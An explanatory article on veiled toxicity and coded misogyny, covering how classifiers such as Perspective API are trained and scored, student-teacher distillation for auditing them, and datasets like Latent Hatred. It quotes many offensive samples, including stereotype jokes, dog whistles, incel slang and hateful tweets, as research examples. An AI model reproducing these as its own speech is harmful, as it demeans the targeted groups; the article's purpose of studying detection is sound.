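# Veiled toxicity and coded misogyny: why classifiers miss them and how student-teacher methods find them

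## How a toxicity classifier is trained and judged

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores or labels text by how abusive it is. Newspapers use classifiers to screen reader comments, gaming platforms use them to screen chat, and AI developers use them to clean training text for language models. Most classifiers detect slurs, insults and threats well. They are much worse at detecting veiled toxicity, which is abuse that is worded harmlessly but implies something offensive.

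One example comes from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a collection of social-media posts that annotators marked for offensiveness and for the group each post targets. The writer of the post claims not to be judgemental and says of seeing a slow driver in the fast lane, "I never assume what gender she is." The joke relies on the word "she" and the stereotype about women drivers, and the annotators marked it as offensive to women. In *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity*, Han and Tsvetkov (2020) included it in a set of offensive posts they collected because Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, scored each one below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, slides on Data Council's site show a Perspective score of 0.9 for "Shut up. You're an idiot!"

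### From labelled posts to a score

People build a modern classifier by labeling many posts as abusive or harmless, rather than by writing rules for it to follow. A training procedure then adjusts the classifier until its scores roughly agree with the labels. The Stanford lecture slides *Logistic Regression* break the simplest version into four parts: a numerical representation of the input, a function that turns the numbers into a score, a measure of error, and a method for reducing the error.

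The numerical representation is an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that a neural network called an encoder computes from the text. BERT-base, a common encoder, produces a list of 768 numbers. The encoder has usually already been trained on large amounts of ordinary text, so passages with similar wording or subject matter tend to get similar embeddings.

A final layer then turns the embedding into a score. It multiplies each number x by a weight w, adds up the results together with a constant b, and squeezes the total z into the range from 0 to 1:

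z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The score p is the model's estimate of the probability that the post is abusive. The loss measures how far that estimate is from the label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln(p) for a post labeled "abusive" and −ln(1 − p) for a post labeled "harmless". An abusive post that scores 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that scores 0.1 has a loss of 2.30.

To lower the loss, training computes its gradient, which measures how steeply the loss would rise if each adjustable number in the model increased slightly. It then moves each number a small step in the direction opposite to its gradient. For the weights in the final layer, the gradient is (p − y)x, where y is 1 for an abusive label and 0 for a harmless one.

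Suppose a post has an embedding of only two numbers, 2 and 1, the current weights are 0.5 and −1, and b stays at zero. The total is 0 and the score is 0.5. If the annotator called the post abusive, the gradient is (−1, −0.5). Subtracting one tenth of the gradient changes the weights to 0.6 and −0.95, which raises the score to 0.56. If the annotator called the post harmless, the same calculation lowers the score to 0.44.

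This procedure does not check whether the label is right. If an annotator labels a demeaning joke as non-toxic, training lowers the joke's score and tends to lower the scores of posts with similar embeddings. In practice, training repeats this step over thousands or millions of posts and usually adjusts the encoder along with the final layer.

The system flags a post when its score is above a threshold that somebody has picked. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent posts. Raising it reduces these false alarms but cannot catch any additional abuse. The right setting depends on what a site does with flagged posts. A newspaper that sends them to a moderator can tolerate more false alarms than a game that bans players automatically.

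### Counting the mistakes

Imagine 100 posts, ten of them abusive, and a classifier that handles them like this:

| Kind of post | Number | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 90 | 2 | 88 |
| Overtly abusive | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Veiled abuse | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 8 | 92 |

Accuracy is the share of all posts that the classifier labels correctly, here 88 + 6 out of 100, or 94%. That is only four percentage points better than a program that never flags anything, which would reach 90%.

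Recall is the share of abusive posts that the classifier flags, 6 of 10, or 60%. Recall is worth calculating separately for each kind of abuse, because the 60% combines 100% on overt abuse with zero on veiled abuse. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are abusive, 6 of 8, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags, 2 of 90, or about 2.2%.

Precision depends heavily on how common abuse is in the sample. Suppose the same classifier, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, screens 10,000 posts, only 100 of them abusive. It catches 60 of those and wrongly flags 220 of the other 9,900, so precision falls from 75% to 21%. Test collections often contain far more abuse than live traffic does, so a classifier's precision may be lower on live traffic than in testing.

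F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, so a small class counts as much as a large one. In the table, F1 is 0.67 for the abusive class and 0.97 for the harmless class, so macro-F1 is 0.82.

That figure doesn't show that the classifier misses all the veiled abuse, because veiled and overt posts share a class. If veiled abuse has its own class and the classifier labels everything it flags as overt, F1 is 0 for veiled abuse and 0.97 and 0.86 for the other two classes. Macro-F1 drops to 0.61, even though the classifier flags the same posts. Macro-F1 scores from two tests are therefore hard to compare without knowing which classes each test used.

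All these measures change with the threshold, but AUC does not. It is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen abusive post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose each overt post in the table outscores all 90 harmless posts, while each veiled post outscores only 45 of them. Then 720 of the 900 possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.80 overall but only 0.5 on the veiled posts alone.

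Real classifiers show this kind of gap. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, reported an AUC of 0.977 for their larger model on English comments from Perspective's own traffic. The same model scored 0.607 on a benchmark of covert toxicity, which includes everyday slights, even after extra training on the task.

### Perspective API

Much of the research on veiled toxicity compares its results with those of a classifier called Perspective. Perspective is an API, an interface that other programs can call, so a website can send it a comment and get back a score. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017. Google's launch post, *When computers learn to swear*, explained that Perspective had been trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled comments and scored new ones by their similarity to comments that people had called toxic. By 2022, according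 to Lees and colleagues, the training data for the newer multilingual model had grown to 38 million records, most of them in English.

Perspective API's official description, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably make other people leave the conversation. Besides the main toxicity score, the service gives scores for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language. It covers 18 languages.

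*The New York Times* was an early partner. According to Perspective API's *Case Studies*, its moderators were reviewing about 11,000 comments a day and could open only a tenth of articles to comment. The paper tripled that number with a tool built on Perspective. By February 2021 Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day, and Jigsaw (2021) listed *Le Monde*, *El País*, the commenting platforms Coral and OpenWeb, and the gaming platform FACEIT as users.

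Researchers also adopted Perspective, partly because it was free. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline in tests of detection systems, and 50 used it to measure the tone of online discussion. Another 29 used it to filter training text for language models, and 61 used it to grade language models' output or to flag the prompts used to test them.

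Hartmann and colleagues argue that many of these papers relied too heavily on the score. A score of 0.8 does not mean that a post is twice as bad as one at 0.4, or that 80% of readers would object to it. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike any real comment section. The company also retrained the model without giving users version numbers. Other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings for testing language models, with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. Two papers that report Perspective's performance a few years apart may therefore be describing rather different classifiers.

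Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests in February 2026 and is not directly helping users move to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to compare new classifiers with Perspective on those texts, but they will not be able to get its scores for any others.

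### Teachers and students

Perspective was a closed model. While it ran, outsiders could send it text and read the scores, but they could not inspect its weights or all of its training data. One way to study a closed model, called the teacher, is to train a second model, called the student, on its outputs.

The technique, usually called distillation, began as a way to save computing power. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) defines it as replacing a complicated model with a simpler one that approximates the original. The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and others. In that paper, the student model learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities, or "soft targets", instead of from bare labels. An image classifier that gives "BMW" a very high probability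 still gives "garbage truck" a tiny one and "carrot" a far smaller one, and these differences indicate which things resemble each other.

Because the leftovers are so small, Hinton and colleagues magnify them. Where a network turns its raw output zᵢ for each class into a probability, they first divide every output by a "temperature" T:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A higher temperature T spreads the probability more evenly across the classes. The student trains at the same high temperature, then runs at T = 1.

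They tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one, the student, made 146 with ordinary training. When the student was also trained to match the teacher's soft targets, it made 74. In another run, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single constant in its output layer, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher produced for images of other digits, which was only possible because the teacher could recognise 3s well.

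A toxicity classifier with a threshold of 0.5 passes both a post scored 0.45 and a post scored 0.05. A student model can learn the difference between them if it trains on the scores instead of the pass-or-flag decisions, which are the same for both posts.

A student model can be any size, and it can be used to study its teacher as well as to save computation. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) used students to audit closed risk-scoring systems, including COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They trained one transparent model to mimic the closed system's scores and a second on actual outcomes, then looked at where the two differed. Han and Tsvetkov similarly used Perspective as a teacher to get a copy whose errors they could trace to particular training posts.

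*Multi-teacher knowledge distillation as an effective method for compressing ensembles* (2023) distinguishes students trained to match a teacher's outputs from students trained to match its internal features or the relations it has learned. A researcher who can find the part of a teacher's internal representation that tracks one concept, such as contempt for a particular group, could in principle train a student on that concept alone.

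Student models also inherit their teachers' faults. Jigsaw's *Research* page lists a study which found that models distilled from large language models often have hidden drawbacks, especially bias around identity. This is a defect for a company that wants a cheaper classifier, but it is useful to someone auditing a closed one, because a student that fails to flag the slow-driver joke has copied the mistake the auditor wants to investigate. However, two models with closely matching scores may reach them in different ways, so what an auditor finds inside the student is only indirect evidence about the teacher.

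## What counts as veiled toxicity

Researchers define veiled toxicity in two ways. The meaning definition covers posts whose wording looks harmless but implies something offensive. The detection definition covers posts that readers find offensive but a specified classifier does not flag. The slow-driver joke meets both definitions because its insult relies on a stereotype and Perspective did not flag it, but many other posts meet only one of them.

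### Meaning and detection

Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, gave an early version of the meaning definition. They compared explicit and implicit abuse to what linguistics calls denotation, the literal meaning of a term, and connotation, its social and cultural associations. Explicit abuse, such as a racial slur, is unambiguous, while implicit abuse depends on connotation and often on context. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021), in *Implicitly Abusive Language*, use a simpler test, under which abuse is implicit if no unambiguously abusive word conveys it.

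A third definition depends on what the reader has to know. *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022) sorted abusive posts about COVID-19 by whether someone who knew nothing about the pandemic could recognise the abuse. Such a reader could not recognise it in a post insisting on the name "wuhanvirus", so that post counted as implicit. This definition is awkward because the same post can be veiled to one audience and plain to another. Regulars on a forum, for example, easily understand codes that outsiders may miss.

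Han and Tsvetkov use the detection definition. They study disguised abuse that is "often undetected by existing tools", and they used low Perspective scores to find it. They acknowledge that Perspective could have given a post a low score for reasons unrelated to implication, such as a misspelling, new slang or an unfamiliar style. The random examples they checked did look covert, but their method also found an openly hostile sexual remark about a forum's female users, which Perspective had missed.

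The definitions differ most clearly on a misspelt slur. Anyone who knows the slur recognises it, so its meaning is not veiled, but a classifier that was not trained on the spelling may miss it. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. They also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a comment, so an insult after that point did not affect the score. If Perspective is the named classifier, the Hindi word and the late insult are both veiled under the detection definition, although no reader would call them veiled.

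### The Latent Hatred corpus

In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) define implicit hate by its meaning, as coded or indirect language that disparages people on the basis of protected characteristics such as race or gender. To build a large collection of it, they started with 4.7 million tweets from the accounts of prominent American hate groups, from 2015 to 2017, and kept those that contained words typical of each group's ideology. They then removed open abuse using an existing classifier, HateSonar, and two lists of offensive terms.

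Three crowdworkers labelled each remaining tweet. The majority votes produced 933 explicitly hateful tweets, 4,909 implicitly hateful ones and 13,291 that were not hateful. Research assistants with more training then sorted the implicit tweets into six classes and removed about 750 that they judged not hateful.

| Class | What it covers | Original tweets | Final corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | Casting a majority group as the real victim of racism | 1,455 | 1,538 |
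| Incitement to violence | Flaunting in-group power, or praising hate groups and their ideologies | 1,176 | 1,269 |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Linking a group to crime or other bad traits, or denying historical atrocities | 1,032 | 1,133 |
| Inferiority language | Implying that one group is worth less than another | 241 | 863 |
| Irony | Sarcasm, humour or satire that demeans a group | 134 | 797 |
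| Threats and intimidation | Implying harm to a group or the loss of its rights | 57 | 666 |
| Other | | 58 | 80 |
| All | | 4,153 | 6,346 |

The final counts are higher because ElSherief and colleagues added tweets a classifier had selected, and posts from two other collections, to the smaller classes. The corpus is therefore a poor guide to how common each kind is. Irony, for example, made up 3% of the original implicit tweets and 13% of the final set.

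For each post, two annotators also wrote an implied statement, which is a plain sentence giving the post's meaning. In one post, the writer tells Mexicans that they came to a white-majority country because they could not build one themselves. Its implied statement is "mexicans are incompetent". Writing implied statements is a practical way to apply the meaning definition, because an annotator can write down an insult that the post does not contain.

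But the filtering step kept any tweet that HateSonar rated offensive from the annotators, however indirect it was. Wiegand and colleagues had a related problem. They took 500 abusive posts from each of five datasets, choosing only posts without any word from their list of abusive terms. On reading the posts, they found that an average of 14.5% were openly abusive in words that the list lacked, with 34.4% in one dataset. A word list is a very crude classifier, so researchers who define veiled abuse by its meaning often end up collecting posts that a classifier missed.

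Some posts also count as veiled under the definition based on meaning but not under the one based on detection. ElSherief and colleagues report that Perspective caught 61.3% of such posts in Latent Hatred, where it was tested on implicit hate (its recall). Only 50.1% of the posts it flagged were hateful (its precision), though, so it was probably responding more to subject matter, such as mentions of race and religion, than to what the posts implied.

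Even people who share the meaning definition draw the line in different places. Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues (2023), in *An In-depth Analysis of Implicit and Subtle Hate Speech Messages*, relabelled messages from seven datasets. They judged 317 of the 617 messages they kept from Latent Hatred's implicit class to be explicit, along with 183 of 353 from ToxiGen, a machine-written collection of supposedly implicit hate. One Latent Hatred tweet labelled implicit shows how this could happen. It contains no slur, but it openly accuses Muslims of always wanting to kill someone.

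### The kinds of veiled abuse

Waseem and colleagues classify abuse by whether it is explicit or implicit, and by whether it is directed at a particular person or generalised to a whole group. The sarcastic comment "you're intelligence is so breathtaking!!!!!!", aimed at a beauty-pageant contestant who had given a poor answer, is implicit and directed. The remark "most of them come north and are good at just mowing lawns" is implicit and generalised, and refers to the ethnic group only as "them". Datasets of implicit hate mostly cover the generalised kind.

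The lawn-mowing remark is an implied stereotype. It links a group to a trait and leaves the reader to infer the insult. The trait can even be positive, as in Wiegand and colleagues' example, "Jews are good at making money", which they note is no longer insulting when said about women. Accusations of crime, by contrast, are abusive about any group. Stereotypes, including these accusations, made up 27% of the 2,500 posts that Wiegand and colleagues sorted.

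Irony means something other than the literal sense of the words, as in the remark to the contestant. A euphemism expresses a hostile thought mildly, as in "I'm not excited about your existence." Both were rare in the sample, where sarcasm made up 0.4% of posts and euphemism 1.8%. Jokes made up 8.7%, but nearly all of them came from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which included posts from forums for offensive jokes. Almost a quarter of the posts didn't fit any of the kinds. Some were as short as "Ouch!" and many made sense only with a link or picture that was missing.

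A dog whistle is a coded term with an ordinary meaning for most people and a second, often hateful, meaning for an in-group. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, give the example of "cosmopolitan", which most people take to mean worldly and some antisemites use to mean Jewish. A speaker who is challenged can claim to have meant the ordinary sense. Their glossary lists 340 such terms in English, 193 from formal or offline speech and 147 from informal talk online. Many replace the name of a group or make a policy sound respectable. Others only show that the speaker belongs to the in-group, and these need not be hateful. "Wonder-working power", for instance, identifies a speaker as an evangelical Christian. The glossary has over 70 terms each for racism, antisemitism and transphobia, but only one labeled misogynistic, so it is little help with coded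 misogyny.

Mendelsohn and colleagues tested how the Perspective classifier handles these terms, using 237 hateful sentences with a blank where the group's name would go. They filled the blank with an ordinary group name, a slur or a dog whistle, which produced 7,665 sentences. The dog-whistle versions scored lowest on average. More surprisingly, the versions with slurs also scored lower on average than those with ordinary names, perhaps because Perspective did not recognise some slurs as referring to a group. The test is rather artificial, since people usually use dog whistles in respectable-sounding prose, and a sentence that calls cosmopolitans disgusting would sound strange to almost everyone. Still, the results are further evidence that a low score does not reliably indicate veiled meaning.

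A microaggression is an everyday slight that expresses a bias about someone's group, often without the speaker realising it. Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues (2024) give the example "You're too pretty for a Black girl" in *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media*. Condescension is talking down to someone, whether or not the remark refers to their group. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) gives the example "Someone of your background must find this task challenging", which is condescending and, if "background" refers to ethnicity, also a microaggression.

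Ocampo and colleagues add a distinction between implicit and subtle messages that applies to all of these kinds. A message is implicit if its hateful meaning goes beyond the literal sense of the words, and subtle if its phrasing makes the hate hard to notice, for instance through a negation, a roundabout phrase or an unusual word order. A message whose writer says he sometimes can't tell North Florida from Nigeria is implicit but not subtle. Another message opens with a modest disclaimer about the writer's knowledge of American law and includes a racial slur mid-sentence, which makes it explicit but subtle. Of 11,247 hateful messages, they labelled 1,238 implicit and only 260 subtle. Before they added extra training examples, their models' best F1 scores were 0.85 on explicit hate, 0.44 on implicit hate and 0.18 on subtle hate, although the test set contained only 39 subtle messages.

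### Hard cases

Suppose a woman posts that a colleague told her she was too pretty for a Black girl. Her post repeats the slight word for word, but it is a complaint about abuse. Gunturi and colleagues cite reports that Facebook and Nextdoor have removed Black users' accounts of racism. They collected 2,000 posts in which people commit racial microaggressions and 1,264 in which Black users recall them. Their best model told the two apart with 95.4% accuracy, compared with 61% for always guessing the larger class. A moderation system would have a harder task, because it would have to pick out both kinds from everything else that people post.

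Reports like this can be common. Wiegand and colleagues looked at 50 tweets containing the claim that homosexuality is unnatural and found that 76% reported the claim in order to oppose it. Those tweets are not toxic under the meaning definition, because their writers imply nothing against gay people. Their status under the detection definition is less certain. If a researcher asks readers only whether a post contains something offensive, they may say yes because of the quoted claim, and a report that the classifier passes will then count as veiled toxicity.

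Reclaimed speech poses the opposite problem, because its wording is overt but it isn't abusive. Members of a group sometimes use a slur for that group among themselves, affectionately or with pride. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) treats reclaimed speech, along with counter-speech, as harmless speech that resembles hate and makes it harder to detect. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective flagged reclaimed slurs too often. Hateful groups can also adopt ordinary words. The dog-whistle glossary includes "goy", a Yiddish word for a non-Jewish person, because antisemites use it to signal to one another.

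Whether a statement is toxic sometimes depends on who says it. Latent Hatred includes the tweet "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans", labelled as irony. It came from a hate group, and ElSherief and colleagues read it as a complaint that Disney hires people who are not white. The same words would be an ordinary complaint about an employer if they came from a Disney employee whose job had just gone abroad. Perspective would give both tweets the same score, because it receives only the text. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to use information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation. They admit that this means holding more personal data, much of it about people whom a leak could seriously harm.

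Jokes are hard to classify when readers cannot agree on the target. Wiegand and colleagues list "Did Stevie Wonder choose these 'models'?" as an abusive rhetorical question. Stevie Wonder is blind, so the joke is that nobody who could see the models would have picked them. Readers who think it insults only the models would call it veiled toxicity but not implicit hate, because it doesn't target a social group. Those who think it also makes fun of blind people would call it both. Irony can also target bigots. A "wow" or "cool lol" attached to a conspiracy theory often means that the writer is laughing at the people who believe it.

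Sincere criticism is the case that matters most for free expression, and researchers generally try to protect it. Ocampo and colleagues exclude criticism of immigration policy from hate speech, and one of the definitions in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) exempts any attack on a person's ideas or opinions, even an offensive one. In *Identifying Implicitly Abusive Remarks about Identity Groups using a Linguistically Informed Approach*, Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer separate abuse of a group from sentences that merely have a negative tone, such as "Muslims despise terrorism".

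These exemptions are hard to apply when a policy is also a judgement about a group. Latent Hatred classes "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" as a threat. The sentence is a policy proposal, but it singles people out by race, which a call for less immigration in general does not. The writer may well be sincere, but that matters little because people can be sincerely contemptuous. It is more useful to ask whether the argument depends on thinking less of the group.

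### Intent, effect or convention

Knowing the writer's intent would settle many of these cases, but no one can observe it. *Lost in Moderation* includes intent in its definition of implicit hate. This excludes most microaggressions, because the people who make them often mean no harm, and it excludes people who repeat a dog whistle without knowing its second meaning. It also favours people who use dog whistles knowingly, because dog whistles are meant to let them deny what they meant.

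Jigsaw defined toxicity partly by its effect, as comments likely to make people leave a discussion. But effects vary from reader to reader. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there, so the toxicity had evidently kept some of them engaged. A victim's account of racism may also upset more readers than the original slight did, though that does not make the account abusive. Hartmann and colleagues also found that Jigsaw's annotators could label a comment toxic if it was rude or if it might drive people away, although Jigsaw's public definition required both.

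The remaining option is convention, meaning what readers who know the setting would normally take the words to convey. This definition includes unintended slights and excludes reports of toxic speech and reclaimed slurs. However, what words conventionally convey can change. In 1988, a group supporting George Bush's presidential campaign ran a television advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black man serving a sentence for murder who had committed rape while on leave from prison. His name worked as a racial dog whistle until critics publicly called the advertisement racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues studied speeches in Congress and found that use of the name quickly spread from very conservative speakers to more liberal ones.

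A list of conventional codes is not enough either. The glossary includes "bankers" and "balance the budget", but most people who use those phrases mean them literally. A list also misses new jokes, which don't rely on an established code, so readers have to infer what they imply. Ocampo and colleagues found that 59% of their implicit messages required such an inference, and that 49% lacked context a reader would need.

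The best test for veiled toxicity is what an informed reader would think the writer is implying about the target, given the context. The judgment depends on what the reader knows. In *ParsHate* (2026), a dataset of Persian tweets, cultural and historical references were the most common form of implicit hate. Annotators agreed on them least, mainly because only some recognised the allusions.

### When the classifier changes

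The detection definition needs much less of this interpretation. Human readers still have to decide whether a post is offensive, but they don't have to explain why, and the classifier's score then determines whether the post counts as veiled. The definition also suits moderators, who have to deal with a missed insult regardless of why it was missed. The serious objection is that the set of posts that count as veiled changes whenever the classifier changes.

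Jigsaw's retraining of Perspective is an example. When Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, the number of prompts rated toxic fell by almost half. If readers still found any of the prompts no longer rated toxic offensive, those prompts had become veiled under the detection definition, though their wording had not changed. They also rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd on the benchmark's main toxicity measure.

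Even the same model can give different answers depending on the prompt. Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, what the terms in their glossary meant. It gave the hidden meaning in 8.5% of its replies when they asked only the question, and in 54.3% when they also defined dog whistles and hinted that the term had a secret meaning. If the named classifier is a language model, whether a term counts as veiled could therefore depend on the prompt.

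The detection definition also distorts comparisons between classifiers. If researchers build a test set from posts that one classifier misses, that classifier will score close to zero by construction. Any other classifier that catches a few of them will look better, even if it would miss just as many posts in a fair sample.

Researchers can partly solve this problem by reporting the classifier's version, the date and the threshold with every result. Perspective's users could report only the date and the threshold, so Hartmann and colleagues list a fixed, citable version among their requirements for a successor. Once Perspective closes, researchers who use it as the named classifier will be able to call a text veiled only if somebody has already scored it.

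What counts as veiled under the meaning-based definition can also change, as the Willie Horton case shows, but it changes when people start to use or hear words differently. That should affect whether a post counts as veiled, while a company's decision to retrain a model should not. It makes sense to use "veiled" to describe a post's meaning, and to treat a miss as a separate fact about a particular classifier on a particular date.

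## Misogyny expressed in code and by implication

Coded misogyny is veiled toxicity aimed at women. It expresses contempt for them, or the view that they belong below men, through in-group terms, irony, stereotypes or implication. The slow-driver joke is a mild example. Researchers have built several datasets of coded misogyny, but they disagree on what misogyny is, which affects how well a classifier appears to perform.

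### Sexism and misogyny

Mangurkar and Stuart (2026), in *Defining and Detecting Online Misogyny*, reviewed 21 papers and found that computer scientists tend to define misogyny by features a program can detect, such as slurs and threats. Social scientists are more likely to define it by its function, which is to punish and silence women who depart from traditional roles. The philosopher Kate Manne, whom Mangurkar and Stuart cite, distinguishes sexism, the beliefs that justify men's higher standing, from misogyny, the hostility that enforces it. On her account, the claim that men are naturally more intelligent is sexist, and a campaign to drive a woman out of politics is misogynistic.

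Few datasets follow Manne's distinction between sexism and misogyny. *Using psychological theory to ground guidelines for the annotation of misogynistic language* (Deligianni, Horne and Doumas, 2026) uses the two words interchangeably, because psychologists usually say "sexism" for both. *BeyondGender* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separates them differently from Manne, defining sexism as prejudice against anyone because of their gender and misogyny as hatred of, contempt for or prejudice against women.

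Psychologists also distinguish hostile from benevolent sexism, following work that Peter Glick and Susan Fiske published in 1996. Hostile sexism is a negative attitude towards women. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes benevolent sexism as portraying women as pure and in need of men's protection, which implies that they are weak and less competent. People who hold this view consider it favourable to women, but it is positively correlated with hostile sexism.

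Hostile sexism can be expressed without overt abuse. One of Deligianni and colleagues' examples is "women use men for money", which contains no slur or threat. It is implicit under Wiegand and colleagues' test because no abusive word conveys the insult.

People often disagree about which statements are sexist. Researchers usually measure agreement between two annotators with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

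Here pₒ is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of posts and would agree on 80% by chance, kappa is 0.5. For the speeches in *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026), kappa between two annotators was 0.30 for hostile sexism and 0.27 for benevolent sexism. Anthropic's Claude matched the labels they finally agreed on with kappas of 0.54 and 0.46. These higher kappas do not show that Claude did better than a person, because each annotator helped decide the final labels and would probably have matched them fairly closely too.

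### How people express it without insults

*The "r" in "woman" stands for rights* (Muti, Emmery and colleagues, 2025) sorts implicitly misogynistic posts into 13 "social dynamics", such as victim blaming, double standards and the dismissal of feminism. The title is a joke of the kind the paper studies, implying that women have no rights because "woman" has no "r".

Many of the posts set rules for women. One complains that a woman "wastes time on internet instead of being a good wife", which assumes that her proper place is at home. Another claims that women go to clubs without their partners in order to cheat on them. Some blame women for breaking rules about chastity and caution, as in the remark that a woman "shouldn't have drunk so much".

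Some writers hide misogyny behind feigned concern. After an Italian student, Giulia Cecchettin, was killed by her former boyfriend in November 2023, her sister Elena publicly blamed a patriarchal culture. A Facebook commenter replied that silence is dignified and that Elena was killing the other murdered women again. The commenter poses as a defender of the victims while implying that a woman who speaks publicly about her grief has no dignity. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues, 2026) uses this comment to show how much a reader may need to know about the news to understand such messages.

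Denial of discrimination is the most contested form. Deligianni and colleagues count as misogynistic the claims that women no longer face discrimination and that feminism has gone so far that men are now oppressed. They accept discussion of men's problems, and would label a post about the fact that more men than women die by suicide as misogynistic only if it blamed women's progress. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, criticize earlier datasets for labelling ordinary debate about gender equality as sexist, and they exclude such debate unless the writer shows personal bias or endorses unequal treatment.

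The narrower rule seems better for a bare statement such as "men and women are already equal", because a person can believe that without thinking less of women. But when the same sentence is posted in reply to a woman who has just described being passed over for promotion, it implies that she is lying or making excuses.

Anti-feminist forums also have their own vocabulary. Incels, an online subculture of men who say they cannot find a sexual partner, use "roastie" as a derogatory term for a woman. Crescenzi and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model from 2024, interpreted "roasties" in one post as something women wear. Definitions only partly solve this problem. In another post, the writer mocks a "roastie" for thinking that women can be "fa", short for "forever alone". The joke depends on the incel belief that any woman can find a partner whenever she likes. When given a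 definition of "roastie", the model produced an explanation about promiscuity rather than this belief.

Ordinary words can also become pejorative. *Hidden in plain sight* (Muti, 2025) treats this as a problem of word senses, in which a program has to determine whether a word in an Italian post has its ordinary or its insulting meaning before it can decide whether the post is misogynistic. In English, "girl" is harmless when it refers to a child but can be belittling when it refers to an adult, and annotators of film dialogue flagged it only in the second case.

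Misogynistic posts can also target men. *Online Misogyny in the Levant* (2026), by 7amleh (the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media), analysed 58,798 abusive posts in Levantine Arabic, published on Facebook and X between January and April 2026. It found that 55.2% of them used language that degrades women, but only 21.3% were directed at a woman. Of the misogynistic posts, 46.3% (roughly 15,000) attacked a man through an absent woman, such as his mother, sister or wife. Much of this abuse is overt, since sexualised insults were among the most common forms, but platforms can still misclassify it. An insult to a man's absent mother fits neither harassment rules, which require an identifiable target, nor hate-speech rules, which require an attack on a group.

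Severity scales add to the problem. In 7amleh's data, 53.6% of the non-gendered abuse was in the highest severity tier, compared with 18% of the abuse that degrades women. 7amleh argues that scales based on how close a post comes to physical violence underrate sexual degradation and threats to a person's honour. A platform that first reviews the posts rated most severe would leave most of the misogynistic ones until later.

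### How much of it classifiers catch

Strathern and Pfeffer (2022), in *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny*, tested Perspective on tweets about the actor Amber Heard, who had accused her then husband, Johnny Depp, of domestic violence. They collected 266,579 tweets from 2019 to 2021 that mentioned her account, and two annotators labelled the 5,000 most retweeted using eleven classes of misogyny, four explicit and seven implicit. A tweet could belong to several classes.

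| Class | Kind | Share of tweets | Average Perspective score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for action or violence | Explicit | 13.6% | 0.504 |
| Personal insult | Explicit | 33.0% | 0.589 |
| Gendered personal attack | Explicit | 14.6% | 0.619 |
| Weak character or intellect | Explicit | 26.5% | 0.577 |
| Cynicism or sarcasm | Implicit | 7.3% | 0.356 |
| Scepticism or distrust | Implicit | 9.2% | 0.527 |
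| Imputing bad motives | Implicit | 11.1% | 0.557 |
| Allegations against her account | Implicit | 10.9% | 0.423 |
| Speculation denying her credibility | Implicit | 6.1% | 0.572 |
| Demonstration of power, such as support for the man | Implicit | 9.2% | 0.436 |
| Taking a position on who is the victim | Implicit | 3.6% | 0.581 |
| Not misogynistic | Other | 34.1% | 0.193 |

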